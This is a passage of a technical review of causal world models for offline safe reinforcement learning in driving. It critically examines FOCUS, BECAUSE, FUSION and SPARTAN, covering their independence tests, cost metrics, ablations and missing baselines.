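*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a world model trained only on rainy days. Cars slow down in the rain and drivers have their wipers on, so the model predicts that turning on the wipers slows the car. It may predict the logged data perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions, because a planner that needs to slow the car could switch on the wipers instead of braking. A later version of the paper, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), attributes such links to the preferences of the policy that collected the data.

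A linear example shows how the error arises. Suppose each unit of rain slows the car by b, and the wiper setting is g times the rain plus some random variation. If that variation is small, rain and wipers nearly determine each other, and many combinations of weights fit the log almost equally well. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which favours splitting the effect between the two. With the rule that Zhu and colleagues use to set the penalty, the wipers get the weight

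$$\lambda=\frac{b\,g}{b^2+g^2+1+\dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_r^2}\Big(1+\dfrac{1}{b^2}\Big)} ,$$

where σ_r² is the variance of the rain and σ_w² the variance in wiper use that rain does not explain. If b and g are both 1 and drivers use their wipers only for rain, λ is about 1/3, so the model blames a third of the slowdown on the wipers. If wiper use varies just as much for other reasons, λ falls to 1/5. Cutting the link from wipers to speed makes the weight zero, however closely the wipers follow the rain.

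Zhu and colleagues prove that each spurious input raises the upper bound on the model's prediction error. The bound on the error in a policy's estimated value grows with the share of spurious inputs and with how far the policy departs from the recorded driving. The proofs cover only linear models for which the true causal graph is already known.

Ordinary training does not remove unneeded links. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) trained plain networks to predict the motion of eight simulated robot systems, then compared the links in the networks with those in the simulator's equations. The share of absent links was orders of magnitude smaller in the networks than in the equations, even when the networks were also trained to match the true strength of every link.

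### Finding links with independence tests

FOCUS, Zhu and colleagues' method, draws an arrow from a variable at the current time step to one at the next only if the first still carries information about the second once certain other variables are known. It checks this with a conditional independence test, whose p-value is low when the data would be surprising without a link.

The test's result depends on which other variables it holds fixed. Rain affects both the wipers now and the speed a moment later, so a test that ignores rain will find a false link between the wipers and the speed. Holding fixed a variable from the next moment can also create a false link. Suppose an alarm sounds in the next moment if the radar is dirty now or if the gap is too short in that next moment. Among moments when the alarm sounds, a clean radar implies a short gap, although dirt on the radar has no effect on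 the gap. FOCUS therefore holds fixed all the other variables from the present moment and none from the next.

Time order also determines the direction of every arrow, so one test per pair of variables is enough. The paper's toy car task has six state variables and one action, so it needs 42 tests. FOCUS then looks for a jump in the sorted p-values and draws arrows for the pairs below it. A separate network predicts each next-state variable, using only the inputs with arrows to that variable. These networks replace the world model in MOPO, an offline method that trains a policy on simulated experience and lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain.

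FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible links correctly. Accuracy fell to 62% when it used a test that detects only linear relations. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 65% when FOCUS also held the next moment's variables fixed. The table shows the average return in the toy car task, where the car must steer to a destination.

| Recordings | FOCUS | MOPO without a graph |
|---|---|---|
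| Random actions | 68.1 | −30.3 |
| Policies from many stages of training | 86.2 | 46.2 |
| One fixed, partly trained policy | −58.9 | −50.1 |

Both methods failed on the third dataset, in which the car followed much the same path throughout. When the car's speed is constant, its velocity in one direction nearly determines its velocity in the other, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them moves the car sideways. A log from a single rule-based driver could have the same problem. But on a simulated pendulum, FOCUS scored 24.9 with data from one fixed policy, compared with 2.5 for MOPO. FOCUS also did well with only a small amount of more varied data added to the narrow dataset, while MOPO needed much more.

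Zhu and colleagues left out most of the standard robot tasks because each recorded time step covers many simulator steps, long enough for an effect to spread to almost every variable. The true graph is then fully connected, and FOCUS becomes plain MOPO. Long time steps cause the same problem in driving. Within a tenth of a second, braking changes little besides the car's own speed, but within three seconds it can change the speed of every car behind.

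### Why the tests are unreliable

FOCUS uses the kernel test introduced in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, 2012), which handles continuous variables without assuming a particular form of relation between them. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) examines why this test finds false links too often. No two moments in a log have exactly the same rain, so the test has to estimate how wiper use and speed each depend on rain, subtract the estimates, and check whether the remainders are related. If the estimates are poor, some of the rain's effect stays in both remainders and looks like a link between wipers and speed.

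According to a theorem cited by He and colleagues, a test that keeps the rate of false links below 5% for every continuous distribution also detects any real link at most 5% of the time. A useful test therefore needs assumptions, usually that relations change smoothly.

The estimates are harder to make in driving because each test has to hold more variables fixed. Each test in the toy car task holds six fixed, while Guillen-Perez's driving state includes 60 numbers for the position and velocity of 15 road users. The estimates are also harder when the driving log covers few situations. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared PCMCI, a method designed for time series, with the standard PC algorithm in tests that included noughts and crosses. PCMCI recovered more reliable graphs when the data covered few situations.

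### BECAUSE

*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned causal graph with learned features and a cautious planner. It distinguishes two kinds of confounder. The first, u_π, links the state to the driver's action, as when hurried drivers both follow closely and brake late. The second, u_c, affects how the present state and action lead to the next state, as road grip does. Once the state, the action and u_c are known, u_π adds no information about the next state, so of the two confounders the transition model needs only u_c.

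For a given u_c, the probability of moving to state s′ is

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}M\,\mu(s') .$$

Here φ turns the present state and action into a list of features, μ does the same for the next state, and the matrix M represents the graph. If the entry in row i and column j is zero, the graph has no arrow from feature i of the present state and action to feature j of the next state. All arrows point forward in time, so the graph cannot contain a loop.

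A hypothetical M for following another car could look like this, over a time step so short that braking affects the gap only through speed:

| Now | Next ego speed | Next gap | Next speed of car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brake or accelerator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed of car ahead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Water on the road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wipers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only eight of the 18 entries are nonzero. The wiper row is all zeros, so switching on the wipers changes φ but not the prediction. This works only if the wipers have their own feature. If φ mixes wipers and water into one feature, no choice of zeros can separate them, which is the identifiability problem again. The theory behind BECAUSE assumes that φ already has suitable features.

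**Estimating the graph.** Training starts with every entry of M set to 1 and alternates between improving the features and re-estimating M. In principle, M minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mu(s')^{\top}K_\mu^{-1}-\phi(s,a)^{\top}M\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|M\|_0 ,$$

where K_μ rescales the next-state features and ‖M‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, so each arrow has to improve the prediction enough to justify its cost. In practice, Lin and colleagues choose the arrows with conditional independence tests, holding all the other present features fixed as FOCUS does, and control the number of arrows through the p-value threshold. In the driving task, the threshold is one in a million. (The appendix states the rule backwards, removing arrows with *low* p-values, presumably by mistake.)

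**Reweighting.** The algorithm estimates M on successive batches of trips and combines the results, giving more weight to conditions in which the behaviour policy π_β was more likely to take the action:

$$\overline M=\frac{\mathbb{E}_u\big[M(u_c)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s,u_\pi)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\pi_\beta(a\mid s,u_\pi)\big]} .$$

Lin and colleagues present this as a way to remove the confounding by u_π, but the formula does so only if u_π and u_c are independent. In that case the weights cancel and leave the plain average of M(u_c). If the same hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, the formula reproduces the confounded average. For the unrecorded cyclist in the first section, the same weighting gives a near-miss rate for braking of

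$$\frac{0.2\times0.9\times0.2}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 13.8\%,$$

which is the misleading figure from the recordings, not the true 4.0%. Hidden causes of this kind need other methods, which a later section covers.

**Planning.** BECAUSE plans several steps ahead with the learned model, takes the first action and plans again. To discourage plans that the log does not support, it subtracts an uncertainty score E(s, a) from the reward:

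$$\overline Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-E(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') .$$

The score comes from an energy model like that of Bica and colleagues, but this one learns from both recorded and artificial transitions. Lin and colleagues make the artificial transitions by combining features from different recorded moments, such as the speed from one and the gap from another. Training converged faster with these transitions than with random examples.

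### What the error bound depends on

Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much less reward the policy earns than the best possible policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as many recordings halve it. It grows with the number of steps in the plan, the randomness of the world and the number of arrows in the true graph. Only recordings of the states the best policy would reach and the actions it would take count as data here. If the best policy needs a manoeuvre that nobody recorded, the bound becomes infinite, even if the graph has few arrows.

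The theorem's bound is also tighter than its proof supports. The proof adds two error terms, one from limited data and one from noise, but the final bound includes only the smaller one. With both terms included, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible states, which is enormous in traffic.

### Eighteen tasks, six of them with cars

The experiments use three simulated environments, each with a training version and a changed version. In Lift, a robot arm picks up a cube whose colour matches its position in training but not in the changed version. In Unlock, an agent in a small grid collects a key and opens a door, and the changed version has more doors. In Crash, another vehicle on the road blocks the view of a jaywalking pedestrian, and the changed version has a different number of pedestrians. Each environment has three datasets, from random, medium and expert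 behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested each dataset in both versions, which makes 18 tasks.

In Crash, the agent earns a reward for *causing* a crash between a pedestrian and a car. It controls the acceleration of the car and the other road users. A high score means the method is good at finding dangerous scenarios, which could be useful for testing other drivers, but it is not evidence of safe driving.

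BECAUSE succeeded in an average of 73.3% of episodes in the training conditions and 43.0% in the changed conditions. MOPO, the best of the ten other methods compared, reached 53.4% and 28.1%. Invariant causal imitation learning, the method of Bica and colleagues, reached 27.2% and 20.2%. These scores use the best result from each training run, which somewhat inflates them for every method.

Three variants of BECAUSE show how much each part contributes.

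| Variant | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| No graph discovery (every link present) | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| Graph estimated once from all the data | 39.3% | 25.2% |

In the changed conditions, removing the penalty reduced performance as much as removing the graph. Estimating the graph only once was worse than having no graph, probably because the tests were run on poor early features and their mistakes then stayed in the model.

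The gain from graph discovery also differs greatly between environments. The next table gives the gain for each environment, in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets.

| Environment | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| Unlock | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Crash | 15.4 | 1.0 |

BECAUSE succeeded in only about 20% of Crash episodes with a different number of pedestrians, regardless of data quality. With expert data, the variant without graph discovery succeeded more often (26.9% against 20.7%). So the evidence that a learned graph helps in new conditions comes almost entirely from the robot arm and the grid world.

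Some other results are more encouraging. BECAUSE's lead over MOPO widened when Lin and colleagues used up to eight times as many confounders. They also tested whether low prediction error was a better sign of success under BECAUSE, since a model that relies on a false cause, such as the wipers, can still plan badly even when it predicts well. In Unlock with medium or expert data, successful episodes made up a much larger share of the low-error episodes under BECAUSE than under MOPO.

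### Does the graph stay the same?

BECAUSE assumes that the causal graph is the same in training and in use. This is a weaker assumption than the usual principle of causal invariance, which da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe as causal mechanisms staying stable across environments. On ice, for example, the graph still has an arrow from the brake pedal to the car's speed, but braking has much less effect. A model trained on dry roads would have the right graph and still predict the wrong stopping distance.

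A real link can also be missing from the log. If no recorded driver hit a parked truck, the data contain no effect of the truck on the car's motion, so the test finds no link and the model can't predict the impact. A fully connected model has no data on the impact either, but it could in principle extrapolate from other obstacles. A missing arrow can hide a danger completely, which is worse than the loss of some accuracy from a false arrow. The strict threshold in the driving task makes missing arrows more likely, because a rare event may never provide enough evidence to pass it.

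Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a graph that stays fixed over time is a simplification. Pandaram and colleagues tested the idea on their eight robot systems, using the simulator's exact equations. In four of them, every part of the state affected every other part at some point. In the other four, only 5% to 19% of the possible links were always absent. But many links were absent part of the time. For example, a robot finger and an object affected each other while the finger pushed the object, but not while the object spun freely.

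In traffic, whether one vehicle affects another depends on the distance between them. A car ten metres behind the ego vehicle reacts to its braking, but one 200 metres behind does not. A fixed graph must either always include the link between two vehicles or always omit it. Including it is safer, but after enough driving almost any vehicle will have affected almost any other, so the graph is no longer sparse.

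BECAUSE also needs a fixed list of variables, and Lin and colleagues designed it mainly for that kind of input. They also tested it on images of the Unlock grid, where it succeeded in 73.6% of changed episodes with expert data, compared with 17.1% for the better of two other methods. But those images always show the whole scene, whereas vehicles on a road come and go.

Suppose the state lists the nearest road users in order of distance. When a motorcycle overtakes a lorry, it moves from second place on the list to first, so the next value in first place depends on the current value in second. Over a long log, each place comes to depend on many others, and the graph fills with arrows that reflect only the ordering. Giving each vehicle its own permanent place avoids this, but then the list has no fixed length, and a car that has just come into view has no earlier state to predict its motion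 from. The poor results in Crash may have a similar explanation, since the changed tests there used different numbers of pedestrians, but the experiments did not check this.

Hidden road users cause a different problem. If pedestrians often step out from behind parked vans, seeing a van helps predict that a pedestrian will appear, and a test may add an arrow from the van to the pedestrian. That arrow is not causal, because towing the van away would not remove the pedestrian. The van is still a useful warning, like the brake lights of the car ahead. The correct graph would include the hidden pedestrian's position, which the sensors did not record.

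A graph that changes with the scene would fit traffic better than a fixed one. Pandaram and colleagues mention several methods that learn such a graph. Some read the links from a network's attention scores, which set how much each input contributes at a given moment. FUSION applies this idea to driving.

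## FUSION, a cost-aware causal transformer for driving

FUSION is a driving policy that predicts its next action from a short history of states, actions, rewards and costs. Lin and colleagues released it in 2023 and published it in a robotics journal in 2024. It combines the constrained decision transformer's two running totals, a world model that takes its links from attention scores, and the bisimulation distance with an added cost term. They report that nobody had combined this kind of state abstraction with offline safe reinforcement learning before, so their experiments are an early test of whether the abstraction helps a car drive safely.

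### A decision problem for many kinds of traffic

The constrained decision problem in the first section assumes that the world behaves the same way in training and in use. Lin and colleagues replace that single world with a family of them, one for each *context* ω, such as a road type or a traffic density. The chance P_ω of moving from one state to the next depends on the context, while the reward and cost functions stay the same. The goal is

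$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } J_R(\pi,\omega), \text{ while keeping } J_C(\pi,\omega)\le\kappa \text{ for every context } \omega .$$

For example, a gap in the next lane is more likely to close in dense traffic than in light traffic, so the same lane change can lead to different next states. The cost function still assigns a collision the same value in both kinds of traffic.

Training cannot check the limit for every context because the log covers only some of them. The network also does not receive ω as an input, so it must infer how busy the road is from recent observations. The formula is therefore a goal, and only experiments can show whether a trained policy meets it.

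The reward increases with distance covered and speed, and includes a bonus for reaching the destination. Colliding and leaving the road each add 1 to the cost, and each time step above 40 km/h adds 0.02 for every km/h over that limit. Above 40 km/h, driving faster raises both the reward and the cost.

### What the network learns to predict

The state has three parts: the car's own motion and its position relative to the next waypoint, a lidar scan with 240 beams, and a bird's-eye view of 84 by 84 pixels in five layers. The bird's-eye view shows the road and the recent paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. A transformer network receives a sequence of these states along with past actions, the reward-to-go R and the cost-to-go C, and uses attention scores to weigh the earlier items in the sequence.

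In machine learning, a "causal" transformer is usually just one in which each item can draw on earlier items but not on later ones. Lin and colleagues intend more than that. They treat the sequence as a structural causal model in which the attention weights represent the arrows. If PA(x) stands for the direct causes of x, the training loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L={}&-\log p\big(R_t\mid PA(R_t)\big)-\log p\big(C_t\mid PA(C_t)\big)\\&-\log p\big(a_{t+1}\mid PA(a_{t+1})\big)-\sum_i\log p\big(s^i_{t+1}\mid PA(s^i_{t+1})\big).\end{aligned}$$

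Each term is large when the network gives a low probability to what happened in the recording. The terms cover the remaining reward, the remaining cost, the driver's next action and each part of the next state. The action term is behaviour cloning, conditioned on the trip's outcome. The paper calls this a *causal ensemble world model*, but unlike BECAUSE, FUSION does not use it to try out manoeuvres in advance. Predicting the next state is an extra training task that should teach the network how traffic develops.

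The formula refers to direct causes, but no training step identifies them. Training includes no independence test, no penalty for unnecessary links and no comparison between environments. In practice, PA(x) is whatever the attention layers use to predict x. If the previous action predicts the next one well, using it lowers the loss. FUSION receives both its past actions and a picture of its own recent path, which are the inputs that give rise to the copycat problem.

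The graph is also coarse because its nodes are whole sensor readings. An arrow from the bird's-eye view to the action does not show whether the policy is braking for the car ahead or for something irrelevant in the same picture.

Lin and colleagues recognise that spurious correlations between states and actions in a log of mixed quality can mislead this model. To address this, they train the encoder with the bisimulation term on random pairs of recorded steps, which should make it drop irrelevant details. The next-state term may work against this, because keeping any detail that helps predict the next observation lowers that part of the loss, even if the detail doesn't matter for driving.

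### Updating the targets on the road

The constrained decision transformer subtracts each reward and cost from the operator's targets as they occur. FUSION also predicts the reward and cost still to come, written R̂ and Ĉ, and picks the more ambitious figure in each case:

$$R_t=\max\{\hat R_t,\;R_{t-1}-r_t\},\qquad C_t=\min\{\hat C_t,\;C_{t-1}-c_t\}.$$

Suppose the operator allows a total cost of 1 and the car drives for one step at 50 km/h, which incurs a cost of 0.2. Subtracting that would leave a target of 0.8, but if the network predicts a further cost of only 0.3, the target drops to 0.3. The policy then imitates recorded trips whose remaining cost was that low. This rule keeps the policy from speeding just because some of the allowed cost is unused.

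The cost target can never rise, since costs are never negative and the rule always takes the smaller number. A single prediction that is too low therefore lowers the target for the rest of the trip. If the car in the example spends two more steps at 50 km/h, the target falls to −0.1, a value no recorded trip can have, so the network has to extrapolate.

The rule also weakens the operator's control. In the example, an initial limit of 5 would give the same target of 0.3 after the first step. This matters only when the predicted cost is below the remaining allowance, which may be uncommon if the recorded drivers often speed. Lin and colleagues do not report how the policy responds to different limits.

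In the FUSION experiments, collisions and road departures end the episode, so speeding is the only cost after which the policy can keep driving, with a smaller allowance for further costs.

### Tests with imperfect drivers and denser traffic

Lin and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that can generate any number of road networks and traffic flows. They recorded 2,000 trips, totaling more than 400,000 time steps, on six types of road. The drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration mainly from its speed and the gap ahead. Lin and colleagues varied the model's settings to make some drivers more aggressive than others. The paper's introduction also mentions data from human drivers, but the description of the dataset includes only rule-based drivers.

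In the *policy mismatch* test, the recorded drivers were imperfect and sometimes unsafe. In the *dynamics mismatch* test, traffic was also 1.5 times denser than in the recordings. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination within 1,000 steps without colliding or leaving the road.

The comparison covered seven other methods, each run with five random seeds. Four were imitation methods: Safe BC, which clones only the safe trips; invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL), from Bica and colleagues; BNN, which estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks; and GSA, which groups states in a hierarchy. The other three were offline reinforcement learning methods with a cost limit of 1. BEAR-Lagrangian and BCQ-Lagrangian stay close to recorded actions and use the usual rising penalty on cost, while CPQ lowers the value of actions that appear unsafe or unfamiliar.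 The last row of the table shows the rule-based expert.

| Method | Cost, imperfect data | Success, imperfect data | Cost, denser traffic | Success, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| ICIL | 11.07 | 76% | 7.29 | 32% |
| BNN | 4.46 | 74% | 19.16 | 59% |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 4.46 | 72% | 7.86 | 32% |
| Safe BC | 12.79 | 47% | 9.44 | 12% |
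| GSA | 13.18 | 34% | 11.88 | 3% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Rule-based expert | 16.02 | 81% | 17.58 | 72% |

FUSION's lead is moderate with imperfect data and large in denser traffic. The most informative comparison may be with the expert, whose success rate fell by nine percentage points in the denser traffic. That fall gives an idea of how much harder the task had become. FUSION's rate fell by eight points and BCQ-Lagrangian's by 40, so FUSION seems to have lost little beyond what the extra difficulty explains. (The expert's results varied a lot, however, with a spread of 15 to 20 points.)

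FUSION's success rate in denser traffic is 23 points higher than BNN's and more than 30 points higher than those of the other methods. Lin and colleagues write that it is more than 30 points higher than the other methods' without making an exception for BNN.

ICIL's result is relevant to invariant representations in general. It came third with imperfect data but lost 44 points in denser traffic, more than any other method in the table. The paper does not describe the environments that ICIL trained on. If they differed only in road type, ICIL had no way to learn which features stay reliable in denser traffic.

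Ranking the methods by total reward would have been misleading. In denser traffic, BCQ-Lagrangian's average reward rose from 111 to 123, above FUSION's 117, even though its success rate halved. A car that drives fast and far before it crashes can collect more reward than one that arrives slowly.

### What the cost figures mean

Most of Safe BC's mean cost of 12.79 with imperfect data must come from speeding, because a collision adds only 1 to the cost and ends the trip. Safe BC failed on 53% of trips. Even if all of those ended in a crash or off the road, they would add only about 0.53 to the mean, or twice that if the car always did both at once.

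It does not take much speeding to reach that figure. The recorded trips last about 200 steps on average, and 200 steps at 43 km/h cost

$$200\times0.02\times(43-40)=12 .$$

The expert's cost of 16 corresponds to driving at 44 km/h throughout. Most of the cost difference between FUSION and the imitation methods is therefore the difference between keeping to the speed limit and exceeding it by 3 or 4 km/h. The measure counts five steps at 50 km/h the same as a collision, but few people would consider them equally bad.

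Crashing early can lower the total cost, because a car that has crashed no longer incurs costs for speeding. This probably explains why the mean costs of Safe BC and ICIL fell in the denser traffic while their success rates dropped sharply.

A low mean cost does not prove safety either. Lin and colleagues correctly point out that an episode with a cost below 1 contains no collision or road departure, but the table reports averages over many episodes. A policy that never speeds but crashes on 90% of its trips would also have a mean cost of 0.90. FUSION had that mean cost in denser traffic and failed on 18% of trips, so at most 18% ended in a crash or off the road. The policy meets the cost limit, but a crash rate near 18% would be unacceptable on a real road.

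CPQ's mean cost of 1.05 is odd, because Lin and colleagues describe the method as so cautious that it lingers near the start. A car that hardly moves has no speeding cost, so this figure suggests that nearly every trip ended in a collision or off the road soon after it began.

Success rates are easier to interpret than costs, but they also count trips that ran out of time as failures. Collisions per trip or per kilometre would be the most direct measure. Lin and colleagues plot how often each method avoided collisions and stayed in its lane on each type of road, but their tables do not include these rates. They also describe two incidents at a roundabout, the hardest of the six road types. In one, FUSION slowed down to keep its distance from the car in front while merging, and in the other it gave way to a driver who cut in from the wrong side of the exit. These incidents show that the policy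 can respond sensibly to other vehicles, but not how often it does.

### What happens when a part is missing

To find out which parts matter, Lin and colleagues trained three reduced versions of FUSION.

| Version | Cost, imperfect data | Success, imperfect data | Cost, denser traffic | Success, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |
| No bisimulation term | 3.46 | 58% | 5.60 | 8% |
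| No world model | 0.67 | 41% | 0.60 | 24% |
| Shorter history | 0.77 | 34% | 0.79 | 34% |

Removing the bisimulation term increased both speeding and failures. Removing the world model left the cost below 1, so this version would still pass a test based only on the cost limit, but it failed on 76% of its trips in denser traffic. At least 16% of all trips in that traffic must have run out of time, because a mean cost of 0.60 allows for crashes on no more than 60%.

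The bisimulation term has a surprisingly large effect. Adding this distance loss raised success in denser traffic from 8% to 82%, whereas Luo and colleagues generally found no benefit from adding one in their robot experiments. The cost term and the offline data could account for some of the difference. The training procedure could be another reason, because the prediction loss updates the transformer and the distance loss updates the encoder. If the encoder learns from nothing else, removing the distance loss leaves it untrained, and the experiment compares a trained encoder with a random one. However, Lin and colleagues also describe the distance loss as a regulariser, which would mean that the encoder learns from both losses. The paper doesn't explain how they trained the encoder in the version without the distance loss.

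The world-model result is also hard to interpret. That version keeps only the cloning term, so it lacks the predictions of reward, cost and next state. FUSION needs the reward and cost predictions to update its targets while driving, so the drop in success could come from worse targets, a poorer representation of traffic, or both.

All three reduced versions did worse than BCQ-Lagrangian in both tests, which is unexpected if each part independently improves an already competent policy. The parts may depend heavily on one another, or Lin and colleagues may have tuned the settings only for the full method. With imperfect data, shortening the history alone made FUSION do 56 points worse. Some of its lead over the other methods may therefore come from using a longer history, which is unrelated to causality.

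### The missing comparison

The natural baseline for FUSION is the constrained decision transformer of Liu and colleagues. It also conditions on reward-to-go and cost-to-go, but it has no bisimulation term and is not claimed to have a causal structure. Lin and colleagues cite that paper, and Liu also co-wrote the FUSION paper, but the transformer is not among the seven baselines. Lin, Ding and colleagues list the same seven in the *FUSION* code repository. None of FUSION's reduced versions can substitute for it, because each keeps at least one of the additions.

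Other tests suggest that the constrained decision transformer would have been a serious competitor. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which shares authors with FUSION, it kept within the cost limit on average over three MetaDrive datasets and earned far more reward than the other two limit-based methods that did so. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine MetaDrive datasets, with less favourable results. In the table, a reward of 0 is the worst recorded trip and 1 is the best, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit.

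| Method | Reward, 2023 benchmark | Cost, 2023 benchmark | Reward, 2026 paper | Cost, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.59 | 7.48 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.24 |

The 2023 benchmark averages over three cost limits, while Keswani and colleagues use a single limit of 5, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither set of scores is comparable with FUSION's, because the recordings, costs and limits differ. But in both sets, the constrained decision transformer has a much lower cost than BCQ-Lagrangian, the strongest cost-limited method that FUSION was tested against.

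The comparison could still have favoured FUSION, because the constrained decision transformer struggles in complex, highly random tasks, according to the 2023 benchmark, and these could well include dense traffic. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of FUSION's success comes from its causal additions and how much from the design it started with.

### Do attention scores reveal causes?

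Lin and colleagues offer one piece of direct evidence for a causal structure inside the network. They averaged its attention scores over 30 trips and found that the first of three layers drew almost entirely on the previous time step. Other links ran from the reward and cost targets to later states and actions, and from earlier states to later value predictions and actions. The entropy of the scores, which is low when attention concentrates on a few items, averaged 29.12 for FUSION and 34.34 for the version without the world model. Lin and colleagues conclude that the world model helps the network capture the structure of the driving task.

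Concentrated attention can equally be a sign of causal confusion. A policy that only repeated its previous action could put all its attention on that action and have an attention entropy of zero. FUSION's first layer concentrates on the previous time step, which includes the previous action, so the pattern fits both a policy that relies on the current traffic and one that relies on its own last action.

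*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) tests attention as a guide to causes and explains why attention can mislead even when predictions are good. Suppose that only the car ahead affects the ego vehicle. A transformer can predict well as long as it gives that car some attention, even if it gives more to a parked van. A rule that keeps only the highest attention scores could then select the van and drop the car.

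Their own model, SPARTAN, turns each link fully on or off for every scene. Training minimises the expected number of connections while keeping the prediction error at about the level of a fully connected model, so a useless link has a price. The count covers indirect connections too. With A^l as the table of links in layer l and I as the identity matrix, the number of routes from each item to each other item is

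$$\bar A=(A^L+I)\cdots(A^2+I)(A^1+I).$$

Information can pass from a van to a neighbouring car in one layer and from that car to the ego vehicle in the next, without any layer linking the van directly to the ego vehicle. Such a route might not show up in the separate attention maps that Lin and colleagues present for FUSION's three layers. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) also treats attention as a measure of causal influence, but it counts the routes through all the layers.

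Lei and colleagues trained SPARTAN and an ordinary transformer to predict the ego vehicle's motion in real traffic recorded by Waymo. Their prediction errors were almost identical, at 0.52 and 0.51. But the ordinary transformer's links differed from human labels of which links were relevant in 10.6 places on average, compared with 6.84 for SPARTAN. Removing vehicles that people had labelled irrelevant changed the ordinary transformer's error by about a third. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective, but the result was clearer in two simulated environments with known causes. In a version of Pong, the ordinary transformer's graph had 6.37 wrong links and SPARTAN's had 1.51, even though the researchers had used the true graph to choose the best cut-off for the ordinary transformer.

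FUSION does not penalize links, so these results cast doubt on reading its attention maps as a causal graph, but they do not show that its policy relies on the wrong things. A penalty does not guarantee the right graph either, and Lei and colleagues do not prove that their method finds it.

### What denser traffic can and cannot reveal

Denser traffic is a sensible test of robustness. FUSION also drove in closed loop, where a policy that merely copied its last action would soon fail because a stationary car would never pull away. FUSION completed 90% of its trips, which rules out the crudest form of causal confusion.

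It leaves subtler forms open, because the experiment did not include a known false correlation that held in the recordings but failed in the test. Denser traffic makes hazards more frequent, but braking for a close vehicle is just as sensible in light traffic. A policy could hold up better by driving more slowly, without learning anything about causes. FUSION's reward fell from 140 to 117 in denser traffic, which would fit that explanation, although its extra failures must also have contributed.

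The failures of the other methods are just as hard to diagnose. BCQ-Lagrangian may have learned to set its speed by the type of road, which becomes dangerous when the same road is busier. Its training data may also have had too few crowded scenes, which is ordinary distribution shift. Lin and colleagues add, without giving details, that the test had different types of "roadblocks" from training, so traffic density may not have been the only change. A test that breaks one specific correlation could separate these explanations, and a later section describes how to build one.

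### Limits and later work

Lin and colleagues name two limitations. All their experiments use MetaDrive instead of a more realistic simulator such as CARLA. The bisimulation term also needs a good model of how states change, which requires varied recordings with good coverage. They suggest trying the method on other vehicle platforms and in traffic where several learning agents interact.

FUSION's code and dataset are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Papers such as *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) cite FUSION as earlier work.

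Later methods have developed different parts of FUSION. Lin and colleagues replaced attention with independence tests in BECAUSE, and Yang and colleagues gave reward and cost separate representations. *DiDrive* (2026) combines a diffusion model with a representation that emphasises risky interactions. Its tests cover three traffic densities and 100 episodes in Town05, a CARLA map outside its training data. Standard offline methods again had trouble in heavy traffic in these tests. Implicit Q-learning, for example, had a success rate of only 33% in the most complex scenes.

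Methods that meet cost limits without a causal representation pose the strongest challenge to FUSION's approach. One of them, FOCAL by Keswani and colleagues, estimates whether a state is *feasible*, meaning that some policy could avoid every future violation from there. During training, it raises the expected reward in feasible states and reduces the expected violation in the others, while keeping actions close to the recorded ones. When driving, it generates several candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. If it estimates that none is safe, it takes the least dangerous one.

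FOCAL kept its average cost within the limit on all nine MetaDrive datasets, averaging a cost of 0.70 and a reward of 0.35. FISOR, an earlier method that also uses feasibility, did too, with a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.36. Keswani and colleagues note that this criterion, like FUSION's, applies to average cost and does not establish safety in every state. They did not compare these methods with FUSION or test them in traffic denser than in the recordings, so it is still unknown whether feasibility estimates alone would have worked in FUSION's harder test.

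## Causes that the recordings leave out

FUSION and the other methods described so far select among features in the log, which does not help when the log omits the cause that matters. Suppose half of all roads are icy, and drivers can see the ice but the log does not record it. Drivers brake early 90% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on dry roads. On ice, the risk of a crash is 10% with early braking and 40% with late braking. On dry roads, it is 1% either way.

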